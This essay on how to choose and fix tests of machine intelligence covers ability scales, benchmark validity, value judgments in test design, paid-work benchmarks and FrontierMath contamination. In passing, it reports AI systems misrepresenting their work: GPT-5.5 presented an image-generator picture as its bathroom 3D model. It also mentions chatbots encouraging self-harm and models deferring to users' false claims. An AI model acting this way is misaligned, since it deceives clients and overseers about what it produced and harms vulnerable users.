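The Sally-Anne task is a well-known test of whether children understand false beliefs. Sally leaves a marble in a basket and goes away, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this task might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. It would presumably get a low rating for atypicality, because the story is in many textbooks and a language model might remember the answer. If we change the story enough to rule that out, a system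 with a social ability of 2 and a quantitative ability of 5 will probably fail. The profile also explains the failure, since the system's social ability is below the level of the task and its quantitative ability doesn't help.

Results on questions that make several demands are harder to interpret. The supplement to the *Nature* version, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), lists a medical question about a 58-year-old man with ratings of 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, 4 for natural sciences and 3 for logical reasoning. A system that gets it wrong might reason well but know too little medicine. For this reason, a question counts towards an ability only if none of its other ratings is higher, so this one counts towards applied sciences but not logical reasoning.

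Abilities measured this way depend much less on the mix of easy and hard questions than ordinary scores do. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower its score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

The abilities also don't depend on which other models the tester includes, which was a weakness of the factor studies. But the levels still refer to people. At level 3, a group of 1,000 people should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who gets the answer right. It is hard to assign a level to a task that no person could do, such as sensing a buried object's electric field.

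### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Several benchmarks didn't measure quite what their designers had claimed. A set of civil service exam questions was supposed to test logical reasoning. It also made considerable demands on nearly everything else the scales cover, except spatial reasoning and verbal expression, so a low score could have many causes.

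Three other benchmarks, TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, tested reasoning about time but covered only a narrow range of difficulty, so they couldn't show much about how good a system was. Most questions in the collection as a whole needed no social or spatial reasoning, so it left out part of what it was meant to measure, a flaw called construct underrepresentation.

Some questions were hard for reasons that had little to do with the ability being tested. Suppose a question contains ten simple additions, and a system earns a point only if it gets all ten right. A system that gets 95% of single additions right will earn the point only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), although the question requires no better arithmetic than a single addition does. The volume scale is meant to identify this kind of difficulty.

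Among the 15 language models in the study, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, did better on logic and, more surprisingly, on understanding other minds. The finding about other minds is less certain than the others because it comes from only about 300 questions.

### How good the predictions were

The usual measure of such predictions is the AUROC. It is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the system got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect predictions give 1.

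The predictor that used the ratings had an average AUROC of 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model to predict success from the text of the questions. It did equally well on familiar tasks, but it reached only 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip for the predictor that used the ratings.

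The estimated probabilities were also accurate, off by about 1 percentage point on average for familiar tasks and 4 points for new benchmarks.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, describes the result as roughly 88% accuracy on new tasks. This looks like the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which isn't an accuracy and was measured on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the AUROC was 0.85. The difference between AUROC and accuracy matters because o1 got 84% of the questions right, so always predicting success for o1 would be that accurate but useless for finding the questions it would miss.

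When Zhou and colleagues compared each model's ability profile directly with a question's demands, without training a predictor, the best average AUROC was 0.76. The profile alone predicts less accurately than the trained predictor, but it is easier to understand.

In *Scales++*, another team (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used 16 of the scales to group questions with similar demands. They then tested models on a few representative questions and estimated the full score. With 0.25% of the questions on a large leaderboard, their estimates were off by 3.2 percentage points on average. This is some evidence that the ratings capture what makes questions alike, though predicting the rest of a benchmark is easier than predicting a new kind of task.

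One worry is that a language model rates the questions used to test language models. But GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, and DeepSeek-V3's ratings predicted success about equally well. A bigger limitation is that the collection has too few very hard questions for the best models. Even though the scales can extend beyond level 5, models can still saturate the questions. The models in the study are now old, and today's best models would need a harder set.

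### How many scales are enough

To build the 18 scales, Zhou and colleagues started from the OECD's list of fourteen abilities rather than searching for whatever predicts best. They adapted seven broad abilities that make sense for text-based models, leaving out others such as hearing, and split some of them to get eleven. Then they added the knowledge scales and ratings of how unusual, long and guessable each question is.

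Prediction was therefore a way to check a list that people had already written. Like factor analysis, it can't show the value of an ability for which nobody has written a scale.

Choosing tests by what they predict can show whether a list is longer than it needs to be. The table gives the average AUROC that Zhou and colleagues obtained with different sets of ratings.

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
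|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Grouped into 11 | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The six most useful | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| A single rating of overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

When the 19 ratings are grouped into six, they predict results on new benchmarks almost as well. The six may have a slight advantage, because the researchers picked them using results from the same collection. Even the single rating does surprisingly well, though the researchers got it just by asking GPT-4o how difficult each question was on a scale from 1 to 5.

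Half a dozen ratings would be plenty if the only aim were to predict success on these benchmarks, but a different set of models might need a different half-dozen. Logical reasoning was the second most useful rating for predicting the Llama models' success, yet it wasn't among the top ten for a group of smaller models based on DeepSeek-R1. A short list also explains less, because knowing only that a question is difficult doesn't show an engineer what to improve.

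The rating for understanding other minds was the least useful of all 19, so applying the rule strictly would mean dropping it first. Zhou and colleagues argue against dropping such scales, saying the scales predict little here because the benchmarks hardly test those abilities. This is sensible, but it means they had some reason to value social ability besides how well it predicted results.

### Matching abilities to jobs

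In August 2026 Prunty and colleagues applied the approach to work. Both studies began with 18 abilities, but the lists differed even though three researchers worked on both. The new list has several kinds of memory, including working memory, which the earlier researchers had considered not very informative about AI systems.

GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated about 19,500 benchmark questions on how much they required each of 18 abilities. The researchers dropped two abilities because the models' ratings of them didn't agree. Questions that needed a lot of one remaining ability often needed a lot of another, so the researchers merged the 16 into eight. They then estimated profiles for six models from Google and OpenAI.

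In a survey to find out what jobs require, 410 employees in fields from warehousing to programming each chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they designed an imaginary robot helper by picking five abilities and dividing 100 points among them. A model's suitability for an activity is a weighted geometric mean of its abilities, with the employees' points as weights.

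All six models were relatively strong in factual knowledge, language and social cognition, and relatively weak in planning and in reasoning about objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. The order of the models barely changed between activities, because employees gave a lot of weight to the same core abilities for every activity, such as planning, language and memory. A single total might have worked nearly as well as the profiles for choosing between these six models.

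Prunty and colleagues present the scores as a way to find promising uses to try. The scores aren't probabilities of success, because the employees rated how important each ability is, not how much of it the work demands. The study also didn't compare the scores with the models' performance in actual jobs.

Employees may overlook abilities they use without noticing. They rarely chose object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, although a warehouse worker without it would have serious difficulty doing the job.

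### Whether enough tests would make the choice unimportant

*Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (Chojecki, 2025) argues that which tests are used matters little as long as testers sample enough of them. Similarly, students preparing for a mathematics Olympiad can solve new problems after practicing on enough problems from past competitions.

The argument treats every possible test battery as a point in a space and relies on two main assumptions:

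- **Scores vary smoothly.** For some fixed number L, moving a distance d through the space changes the score by at most L × d.
- **The tested batteries are dense.** Every possible battery is within a small distance δ of one that the system has taken.

Chojecki concludes that a system reaching a threshold on all the tested batteries will score at least that threshold minus 2Lδ on every other battery. With a threshold of 0.80, an L of 0.2 and a δ of 0.1, the guaranteed minimum is 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76.

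This guarantee is less helpful than it sounds, because the distance depends partly on the system's own results. Two cases are close only if the system's scores are similar in both. So before running a new battery, a tester can't know how close it is to the old ones without assuming how the system will do on it, which the guarantee was supposed to establish.

Smoothness can also fail in a more ordinary sense, because a small change to a problem can have a large effect on performance. For example, when Mitchell and Lewis rearranged the alphabet in their letter puzzles, the GPT models scored much lower.

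Even if both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the collection the tester samples from. Lippmann's committee, for example, could have run a thousand tests of football, boxing and golf without finding out who could swim. Chojecki describes the space as divided into separate regions by task family, with smooth variation within each region, so somebody has to decide on the families first.

Even with a large and varied collection, Zhou and colleagues' predictions were noticeably worse on benchmarks from outside the training data. They hypothesize that covering more combinations of demands would close the gap, which is much like assuming a dense sample.

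### Choosing what to predict

A designer who chooses abilities for their predictive value must first choose which tasks to predict. Zhou and colleagues took most of their benchmarks from AI conferences in 2024, so an ability did well in their analysis if it helped predict results on tasks that AI researchers had recently thought worth testing. If half of those benchmarks had been about music, musical ability might have looked essential.

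In the workplace survey, warehouse workers gave more points than average to spatial reasoning, and people in hospitality and sales gave more to understanding what others think. A test battery designed to predict warehouse work would therefore differ from one designed to predict hospitality or sales work, and each group would be right about what its own work requires. The scope problem remains, because the designer now has to justify a list of tasks instead of a list of abilities.

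That may still be progress, since people can often agree on tasks when they can't agree on what intelligence is. Two doctors might disagree about whether good eyesight is part of intelligence, but both would expect the hospital's X-ray software to find fractures. Prunty and colleagues make the related argument that employees are better at describing their own work than at forecasting what AI can do, and that the demands of work change more slowly than AI does. Their survey gives this some support, since employees recruited through companies and people recruited online largely agreed on which abilities each activity needs, with an average correlation of 0.80.

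Target tasks also make mistakes easier to find. If a battery predicts that a system will handle customers' complaints well but the system handles them badly, the designer knows that the battery omits or mismeasures something. Researchers may never find such clear evidence that a definition of intelligence is mistaken.

Choosing tests by what they predict works best when the tester has a definite use in mind. A tester comparing the general intelligence of two machines has no specific workplace, such as a hospital or warehouse, to supply the tasks, and needs a set that doesn't favour one user's purposes. The tester could draw tasks from paid work, but these would leave out a lot of what people do with their minds. Someone who objected to a list of abilities because it left out music would presumably object to a list of tasks that left it out too.

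## Deciding which abilities are worth measuring

Someone who complains that an intelligence test leaves out music may mean that musical ability is part of intelligence, or only that people ought to find out how musical a machine is. The first claim is about what intelligence includes, while whether the second is right depends on who would use the result and how. The two claims are easy to confuse because "intelligent" is a compliment, so leaving an ability out of an intelligence test can sound like calling it unimportant.

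### Speed, empathy, music and honesty

A self-driving car that takes two seconds to notice a pedestrian is dangerous however well it reasons, so anyone buying one should measure its reaction speed. That doesn't make speed part of intelligence, since a pocket calculator is fast at arithmetic without being intelligent.

Understanding ordinary sentences is surely part of intelligence, but testing it separately in a leading language model would now be a waste of time. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) found in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that the tests OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023 included several that measured only basic functions of this kind. By late 2025, leading companies had almost stopped publishing such tests.

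Empathy is a harder case because it includes both recognising that a customer is upset and wanting to help. The first is an ability, and a tester can mark the answers right or wrong. The second is more like a tendency. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) lists empathy, altruism and self-control among the competencies of human-level intelligence. Mineault and colleagues point out that testers don't need to settle whether machines feel anything to check whether a system notices emotional cues and responds in a way that is good for the person. This is worth testing because chatbots have encouraged people to harm themselves.

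Musical judgment might mean the ability to tell which of two performances is better. A music publisher would want to measure this ability in a machine, while a court that needs a translator wouldn't, and neither has to decide whether it is part of intelligence. But two good musicians may disagree about the performances, so the test's designer has to decide whose judgment counts.

Honesty is worth measuring, but it is a tendency (what a system usually does) rather than an ability (what it can do when it tries). A very intelligent machine could have very little honesty. A dishonest system may know the right answer and give another one, and lying well can take considerable intelligence because the liar has to keep track of what other people know.

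### The argument that choosing tests involves values

If purposes decide what is worth measuring, a designer can't choose tests on technical grounds alone. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Making Intelligence*, argue for this conclusion by comparing IQ tests with the benchmarks of machine learning. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. "Intelligent" describes and praises at the same time. Philosophers call a concept like this a thick concept. "Open-minded" and "healthy" are other examples.
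2. Nobody can test everything, because the number of possible tasks is enormous and may be infinite.
3. Facts alone don't determine which tasks matter enough to include. That also depends on what people want machines to do.
4. The choice affects people, because tests influence which machines companies build and how institutions treat the people who take them.

They conclude that designers can't avoid ethical, social and political values, and should state the ones they rely on.

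They draw on *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) for the second premise. Its title comes from a children's book in which *Sesame Street*'s Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, but the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues say that benchmarks claiming to measure general ability have the same flaw, and that adding more tests wouldn't fix it.

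Raji and colleagues use the term "samples of convenience" for selections like those behind two famous benchmarks, GLUE and ImageNet. GLUE is a set of tests of "general language understanding". Its designers asked colleagues for suggestions and received 30, then dropped many for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for models to improve. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, took its categories from an existing database of English words. In one analysis, 45% of its pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

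These examples show carelessness more clearly than values. A linguist with a good theory of language understanding could have improved GLUE without discussing ethics, and Raji and colleagues say they would expect a real test of general ability to follow such a theory. The third premise therefore needs other support.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li find value judgments in the evidence for IQ tests. Psychologists defend these tests partly by showing that the scores predict health, education and success at work, outcomes they chose because people care about them. How much accuracy is enough also depends on the consequences of mistakes, and can't be derived from a theory of classification. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who remarked that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but that someone planning to eat a mushroom might want 99% or more.

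Good evidence supports the fourth premise. British schools used intelligence tests to sort children into longer, more academic courses or shorter, less academic ones. If the first group also gets better teaching, those children will do better later, and the test will seem to have predicted more than it did.

The choice of test can affect which methods researchers develop. In the 1960s, chess led AI researchers to concentrate on methods for searching through possible moves and neglect other problems. A popular benchmark also attracts money and effort to the methods that do well on it, which then improve further. Nobody knows how well the neglected methods would have done with the same investment.

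One way to resist the argument is to replace the thick concept of intelligence with a technical one. Some psychologists would define intelligence as g, a statistical result that carries no praise. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that this helps only at the top of the hierarchy of abilities. Researchers still disagree about the broad abilities below g, whose number and content vary with the tests used.

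### Can values choose the topic and then stay out?

A doctor measures blood pressure because health matters, but the reading doesn't depend on how much the doctor cares. Similarly, people's values might determine what they test without biasing the measurement.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li largely accept this. They say that once researchers have settled background questions, such as which tasks to include and what kind of validity to require, they should judge the research only by considerations that help them reach the truth. So their argument doesn't justify a designer adjusting unwelcome results.

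A designer's values affect the choice of what to test, but they need not affect the scores when everyone can agree on the right answers, as in a test of repeating digits. Keeping values out of the scores is harder when the ability being tested is itself a matter of values. A test of whether a model can detect offensive comments needs an answer key, and people from different cultures label the same comments differently, so the designer's values can affect the scores too. The best remedy is probably to make a more specific claim, such as that the model agrees with the labels of 500 Canadian adults. That is a factual claim about the model, and people who dislike the standard can ignore the result.

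Choosing what to measure according to what people care about does not necessarily make the measurements suspect. Nobody distrusts a geologist's measurements of volcanoes because the geologist chose not to study rivers. Tests of machine intelligence differ mostly in what their results are called. Calling one model more intelligent than another praises it, and a benchmark name like "general language understanding" encourages people to apply that praise more broadly than the tasks justify.

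Describing a benchmark more modestly avoids much of this problem. SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, averages eight language tasks into one score and presents it as a measure of progress towards general-purpose language understanding. HELM, a later benchmark for language models, uses tasks chosen to represent socially important uses, including toxicity detection. It reports several measures besides accuracy and lists what it leaves out. HELM's choices also depend on values, but readers can see those values and object to them.

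### Different purposes, different batteries

Two testers can therefore agree about what intelligence is and still need different batteries. The table compares four common purposes.

| Purpose | What belongs in the battery | What the tester can leave out | Most useful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding minds | Tasks that reveal how a system gets its answers | Whether anyone would pay for the answers | The pattern of errors |
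| Forecasting economic effects | A sample of paid work | Things people do only for themselves | The share of work done to an acceptable standard |
| Tracking dangers | Abilities that could cause serious harm | Harmless skills, however impressive | The highest level reached on each ability |
| Marking progress | Everyday tasks that combine many abilities | Exact estimates of single abilities | Whether the system managed the task |

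A researcher who wants to understand minds may value a test that has no other use. Computer-vision models, for example, rely more on texture and less on shape than people do when identifying objects. A picture of a cat with an elephant's skin would make a good test item, because the answer "elephant" would show that the model had relied on texture.

An average score is of almost no use to someone tracking dangers, because a system that fails at 99 harmful tasks but succeeds at breaking into a power company's computers is still dangerous. Missing a dangerous ability could also be far worse than raising a false alarm. Philosophers of science call this the argument from inductive risk: when mistakes have serious consequences, values should affect how much evidence researchers demand. A safety tester might reasonably ask for strong evidence that an ability is absent, and give the system as much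 help as possible in demonstrating it.

Adams and colleagues proposed milestones that grew out of a 2009 workshop on artificial general intelligence, including learning unfamiliar video games, working through a school reading curriculum and taking part in a high-school class. The best known is the coffee test, based on a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A robot must knock at the door of a house it has never seen, explain why it has come, find the kitchen, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Most ten-year-olds could do this with a little experience.

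The coffee test requires vision, speech, planning, physical reasoning and some tact, in case the robot knocks at the wrong door, but no algebra. Adams and colleagues therefore listed 14 areas of competency, from perception to building things, and wanted the tasks for each scenario to cover all of them. They called the list intuitive and admitted that their scenarios might neglect the arts. They suggested that a system doing well in half the areas would have made very substantial progress, and that one doing well in 90% would be close to the goal. Scoring by the share of areas gives attention the same weight as reasoning, which is a judgment about which abilities matter.

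### Paid work as the test

Adams and colleagues took their overall goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field. Nilsson said in 2005 that human-level AI would mean that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". He wanted one system that could learn, and that people could teach, to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special program for each.

Two benchmarks from October 2025 come close to the first half of this idea. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) takes tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and bases them on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The best models at the time produced work approaching the quality of these experts' work.

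*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects include animation, architecture, product design and audio production, and half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. People compare the machine's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system succeeded on 2.5%.

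Two teams with the same purpose got nearly opposite results in the same month. Mazeika and colleagues explain that GDPval tests particular kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, while their own index uses whole projects and includes much more visual and audio work. Both are reasonable samples of paid work, but a reader who saw only one result would have formed a very different view of how soon AI might replace people than a reader who saw only the other.

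Scores on the index have since risen quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports the best result as 16.1% and dates it to July 2026. Stronger models have appeared since then.

The score also depends on how the tester weights the projects. They are worth $143,991 in total, and the most expensive cost over $10,000. That project contributes 0.4% of the score if the tester counts all projects equally, but about 7% if the tester weights them by price. Equal weighting is better for estimating how many commissions a machine could take over, and weighting by price is better for estimating how much income freelancers could lose.

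Music belongs in this battery whether or not it counts as part of intelligence. The Center for AI Safety notes that a skilled professional can transcribe music quickly but the models still can't, although they can finish hours' worth of coding in minutes. In general, the models' success rate didn't fall on projects that took people longer.

Even a perfect score on either benchmark wouldn't meet Nilsson's standard. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for that. An employee often has to find out what the task is, who knows the background and which earlier decisions still apply.

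Their colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to include more of this by testing models on Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

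### How ease of measurement decides

Designers often leave out an ability because it is hard to test, whatever their purpose. Mazeika and colleagues began with 64 categories of freelance work. They excluded physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's position in search results), and work that people couldn't easily judge on a web page. This left 43 categories, of which 23 appear in the final set. They also dropped projects that required dealing with other people, so their index of remote work provides little evidence about negotiation or handling a difficult client.

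Mineault and colleagues looked for similar gaps in the tests that AI companies publish with new models. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected every benchmark in the launch documents of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which gave 37 in all.
2. They took a list of mental functions that other researchers had sorted into three levels. Level 1 contains functions that AI already performs well, such as understanding language. Level 2 contains those with partial progress, such as planning and working memory. Level 3 contains those that AI researchers have rarely explored, such as cognitive flexibility, social reasoning, self-reflection and lifelong learning.
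3. They had GPT-5.2 decide which functions each benchmark was designed to test, and gave the benchmark the highest level among them.
4. They repeated the classification 50 times to see whether it was stable.

Almost all the benchmarks were at level 2. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires flexibility because every puzzle has a new rule, and τ²-bench, which requires a model to cooperate with customers who need support.

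Because each benchmark is counted only at its highest level, one that needs a little social reasoning and a lot of planning counts as social, which makes the shortage at level 3 more striking. Repeating the classification, however, shows only that GPT-5.2 is consistent. People would have to classify the same benchmarks to check whether it is right. The labels also describe what the designers meant to test, and Zhou and colleagues found that benchmarks often measure something else.

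The result also follows partly from how the levels are defined. If level 3 means "rarely explored in AI", few AI benchmarks should be expected to test functions at that level. The list of missing functions is therefore more informative than the count. Finally, the study covers only what three companies published with models from late 2025, and they may have run other tests.

Mineault and colleagues convincingly explain the gap by pointing out that some mental processes leave little trace in recordable behaviour. People monitor their own thinking privately, a flash of insight happens only once, and much social reasoning takes place in private conversations.

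In one example, three leading models of the time were asked to build a web page for practising three chess problems, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but usually included impossible positions, a mistake that standard chess software could have caught. In sessions with Claude Code, the model kept repeating a failing approach even after feedback. A test of coding skill might have given this code high marks, although the models had failed to check their own work.

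Work with no single right answer is expensive to grade. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent, which it adjusted to match their verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, the agent was much too lenient. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when the human judges passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when they passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress. But it couldn't be used to estimate how much work a machine can do.

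Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A program that can check an answer automatically can also supply feedback for training, so the tasks that are easiest to test are often the easiest to improve on. A battery that consists mainly of such tasks therefore tends to leave out the abilities where machines are weakest, and its average score will make machines look more capable than they are.

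### Testing tendencies as well

In one of the freelance projects, a client wanted a bathroom redesign with realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model, then delivered an attractive picture from an image generator as if it showed that model. A client would want to know how well the system can design a bathroom and how often it misrepresents its work like this.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose a science of such tendencies, which they call dispositions. They would give each AI system a profile that covers, among other things:

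- whether its confidence matches its accuracy
- whether it keeps track of where its information came from
- how easily a user can talk it into a false belief
- whether it behaves the same way when the context changes
- whether its behaviour drifts over time

Two systems with equal scores can deserve very different amounts of trust. To measure how suggestible a system is, for example, a tester could ask the same questions twice, once neutrally and once with a user who confidently states a wrong answer. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the system evidently knows many of the answers but often defers to the user.

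One recommended tool, signal detection theory, separates an ability from a tendency mathematically. Suppose two models have to accept or reject each of a set of statements, half of which are true.

| | Accepts true statements | Accepts false statements | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Model B | 98% | 50% | 74% |

Models A and B are equally good at telling true statements from false ones, although model A looks more knowledgeable. Model A accepts 84% of true statements and 16% of false ones, while model B accepts 98% and 50%. Signal detection theory converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Model A's percentages become 1 and −1, and model B's become about 2 and 0. The distance between a model's two positions measures how well it can tell true statements from false ones, and it is about 2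 for both models. The midpoint measures how readily a model accepts statements, and it is higher for model B (about 1) than for model A (0).

Tendencies are harder to test than this example suggests. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that a model can output "I may be wrong" and still be badly overconfident, so a tester has to observe its behavior rather than rely on its description of itself. A tendency may also change when a company updates the model or gives it new instructions. They would therefore tie each profile to one version of a system and one field of use, and keep repeating the tests.

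None of this makes honesty or caution part of intelligence, and some definitions deliberately exclude them. Gignac and Szodorai's definition counts only a system's maximal capacity, and Legg and Hutter's measure gives full credit to an agent for lying when that increases its reward.

There is a good practical reason to report ability and honesty separately. If a tester averages the two scores, a brilliant but dishonest system that scores 95 for ability and 25 for honesty gets 60, and so does a mediocre but truthful system that scores 40 and 80. Someone tracking dangers needs above all to find the first system, and the average doesn't distinguish it from the second. Separate scores do, and they also let people who disagree about whether honesty is part of intelligence use the same results.

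A few cases are hard to classify as either an ability or a tendency. Estimating how likely an answer is to be right is an ability, which Google DeepMind's framework includes under metacognition, but telling the user about the doubt is a tendency. When a system gives a wrong answer with complete confidence, a tester may need further experiments to find out whether its estimate was poor or it failed to report its doubt.

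## Whether the range of tests can be fixed in advance

A tester who has decided what to measure, and for whom, must also decide how long to keep that choice. Leading AI systems change every few months, so a list of tests can quickly become outdated. But if the tests change as often as the systems, it is hard to tell whether the systems have improved.

A tester might want to fix three things in advance, and some need to last longer than others. The definition of intelligence has to last longest, but it can stay fairly vague. Legg and Hutter's phrase about achieving goals in a wide range of environments has lasted since 2007 because it doesn't name any tasks. A good argument might justify changing the definition, but the launch of a new model wouldn't.

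A test of a single claim made at a particular time has to be exact, but it doesn't have to last. Suppose a company says in March 2027 that its model can do the job of a hotel's night receptionist. The company and the tester should agree beforehand on the sample of calls, the software and the pass mark, and keep them fixed until the results are in, after which they can discard the test.

A test for comparing systems over many years is hard to design because it has to be both exact and durable. If the questions change, a higher score may not mean a better system, but if they stay the same, the best systems will eventually all score close to 100%.

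### The argument against a fixed battery

The usual argument against fixing a test battery has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A fixed battery contains a finite number of tests.
2. Once developers know the tests, they train their systems to pass them.
3. New systems have abilities that no earlier list foresaw.
4. Passing a fixed battery is therefore never sufficient.

Besold could imagine a machine with a separate module for every test because the battery is finite. But a finite sample can support a conclusion about a much larger collection. Suppose a tester draws 100 questions at random from a very large stock, and a system answers them all correctly. A system that could answer only 97% of the stock would get all 100 right about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the tester can be fairly confident that this system can answer more than 97%.

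This reasoning fails if the builders know which 100 questions will be asked. It also applies only to the pool the questions were drawn from, so a perfect score on tax questions gives no such guarantee about music. Finiteness is therefore a problem mostly because of the other two premises.

### FrontierMath and the worry about training

FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is a good test of the second premise. For Tier 4, its hardest part, professors and postdoctoral researchers typically spent weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into a question whose answer could be checked automatically. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September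 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems in Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had memorised answers, we would expect them to do better on the 28 than on the 20, but two earlier models did better on the 20. The figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

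| Model | Solved, of the 28 problems OpenAI could see | Solved, of the 20 held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

This is good evidence against large-scale memorisation, though the 20 problems may have been easier. Epoch could check by looking at models from companies that had no access. If those models did even worse on the 28 relative to the 20, OpenAI's models may have had some help.

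Memorisation is unlikely to explain much of Astra's score, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the revised Tier 4. Epoch had removed only seven problems, so unless OpenAI's access had grown, at least 13 of the problems Epoch had withheld from it remained, and Astra missed at most one of them.

The 5% and 97.6% scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems across the collection. In Tier 4, the revision corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, two of them public. The early scores may have been too low, but not by enough to explain the rise. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved only three of its problems across all attempts. Even if they were credited with all 12 corrected problems, they would have solved at most 15 of the 41 non-public problems, or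 37%.

Developers could still have trained for this kind of problem without seeing the questions. A question with one checkable answer is convenient for training, and a model can sometimes find the answer without a proper argument. The first three solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that AI had previously found numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Another contributor, Joel Hass, gave GPT-5.2 Pro a harder version of a problem it had just solved, and it solved that too.

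Problems are better evidence when few people have seen their solutions. The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of ten right in June 2026. On a new set in October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, a system built around Astra, solved nine (First Proof, 2026).

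The rise in Tier 4 scores therefore seems to reflect mostly real gains in mathematics, although training on known tests does happen. The scores are useful for testing the claim that AI can solve such problems, but they can now hardly show whether the next model is better than Astra.

### Abilities that nobody listed

Burnell and colleagues already had to add text perception to their taxonomy, and they write that it "seems certain" that AI systems will develop other abilities that don't fit neatly into it. They want later versions to identify and include these abilities.

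Whether it matters that a test omits an ability depends on the claim being made. A hotel's test for night receptionists is still fine if one of them turns out to be able to detect electric fields. But if someone claims that one machine is more intelligent than another, including an omitted ability could reverse the ranking.

New abilities can also change what an old test measures. Repeating digits after hearing them once tests memory in people, but a language model that still has the digits in its input can copy them out, however many there are. Keeping a test's questions the same therefore doesn't guarantee that it will measure the same ability.

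The argument's conclusion leaves out what passing is supposed to be sufficient for. No battery of tests, fixed or changing, could show that a machine has every ability that anyone might one day count as intelligence. But passing a fixed battery can be sufficient for a claim about what a machine can do on a given date, if the developers haven't seen the questions and the questions cover what was claimed.

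### Fixing the rules instead of the questions

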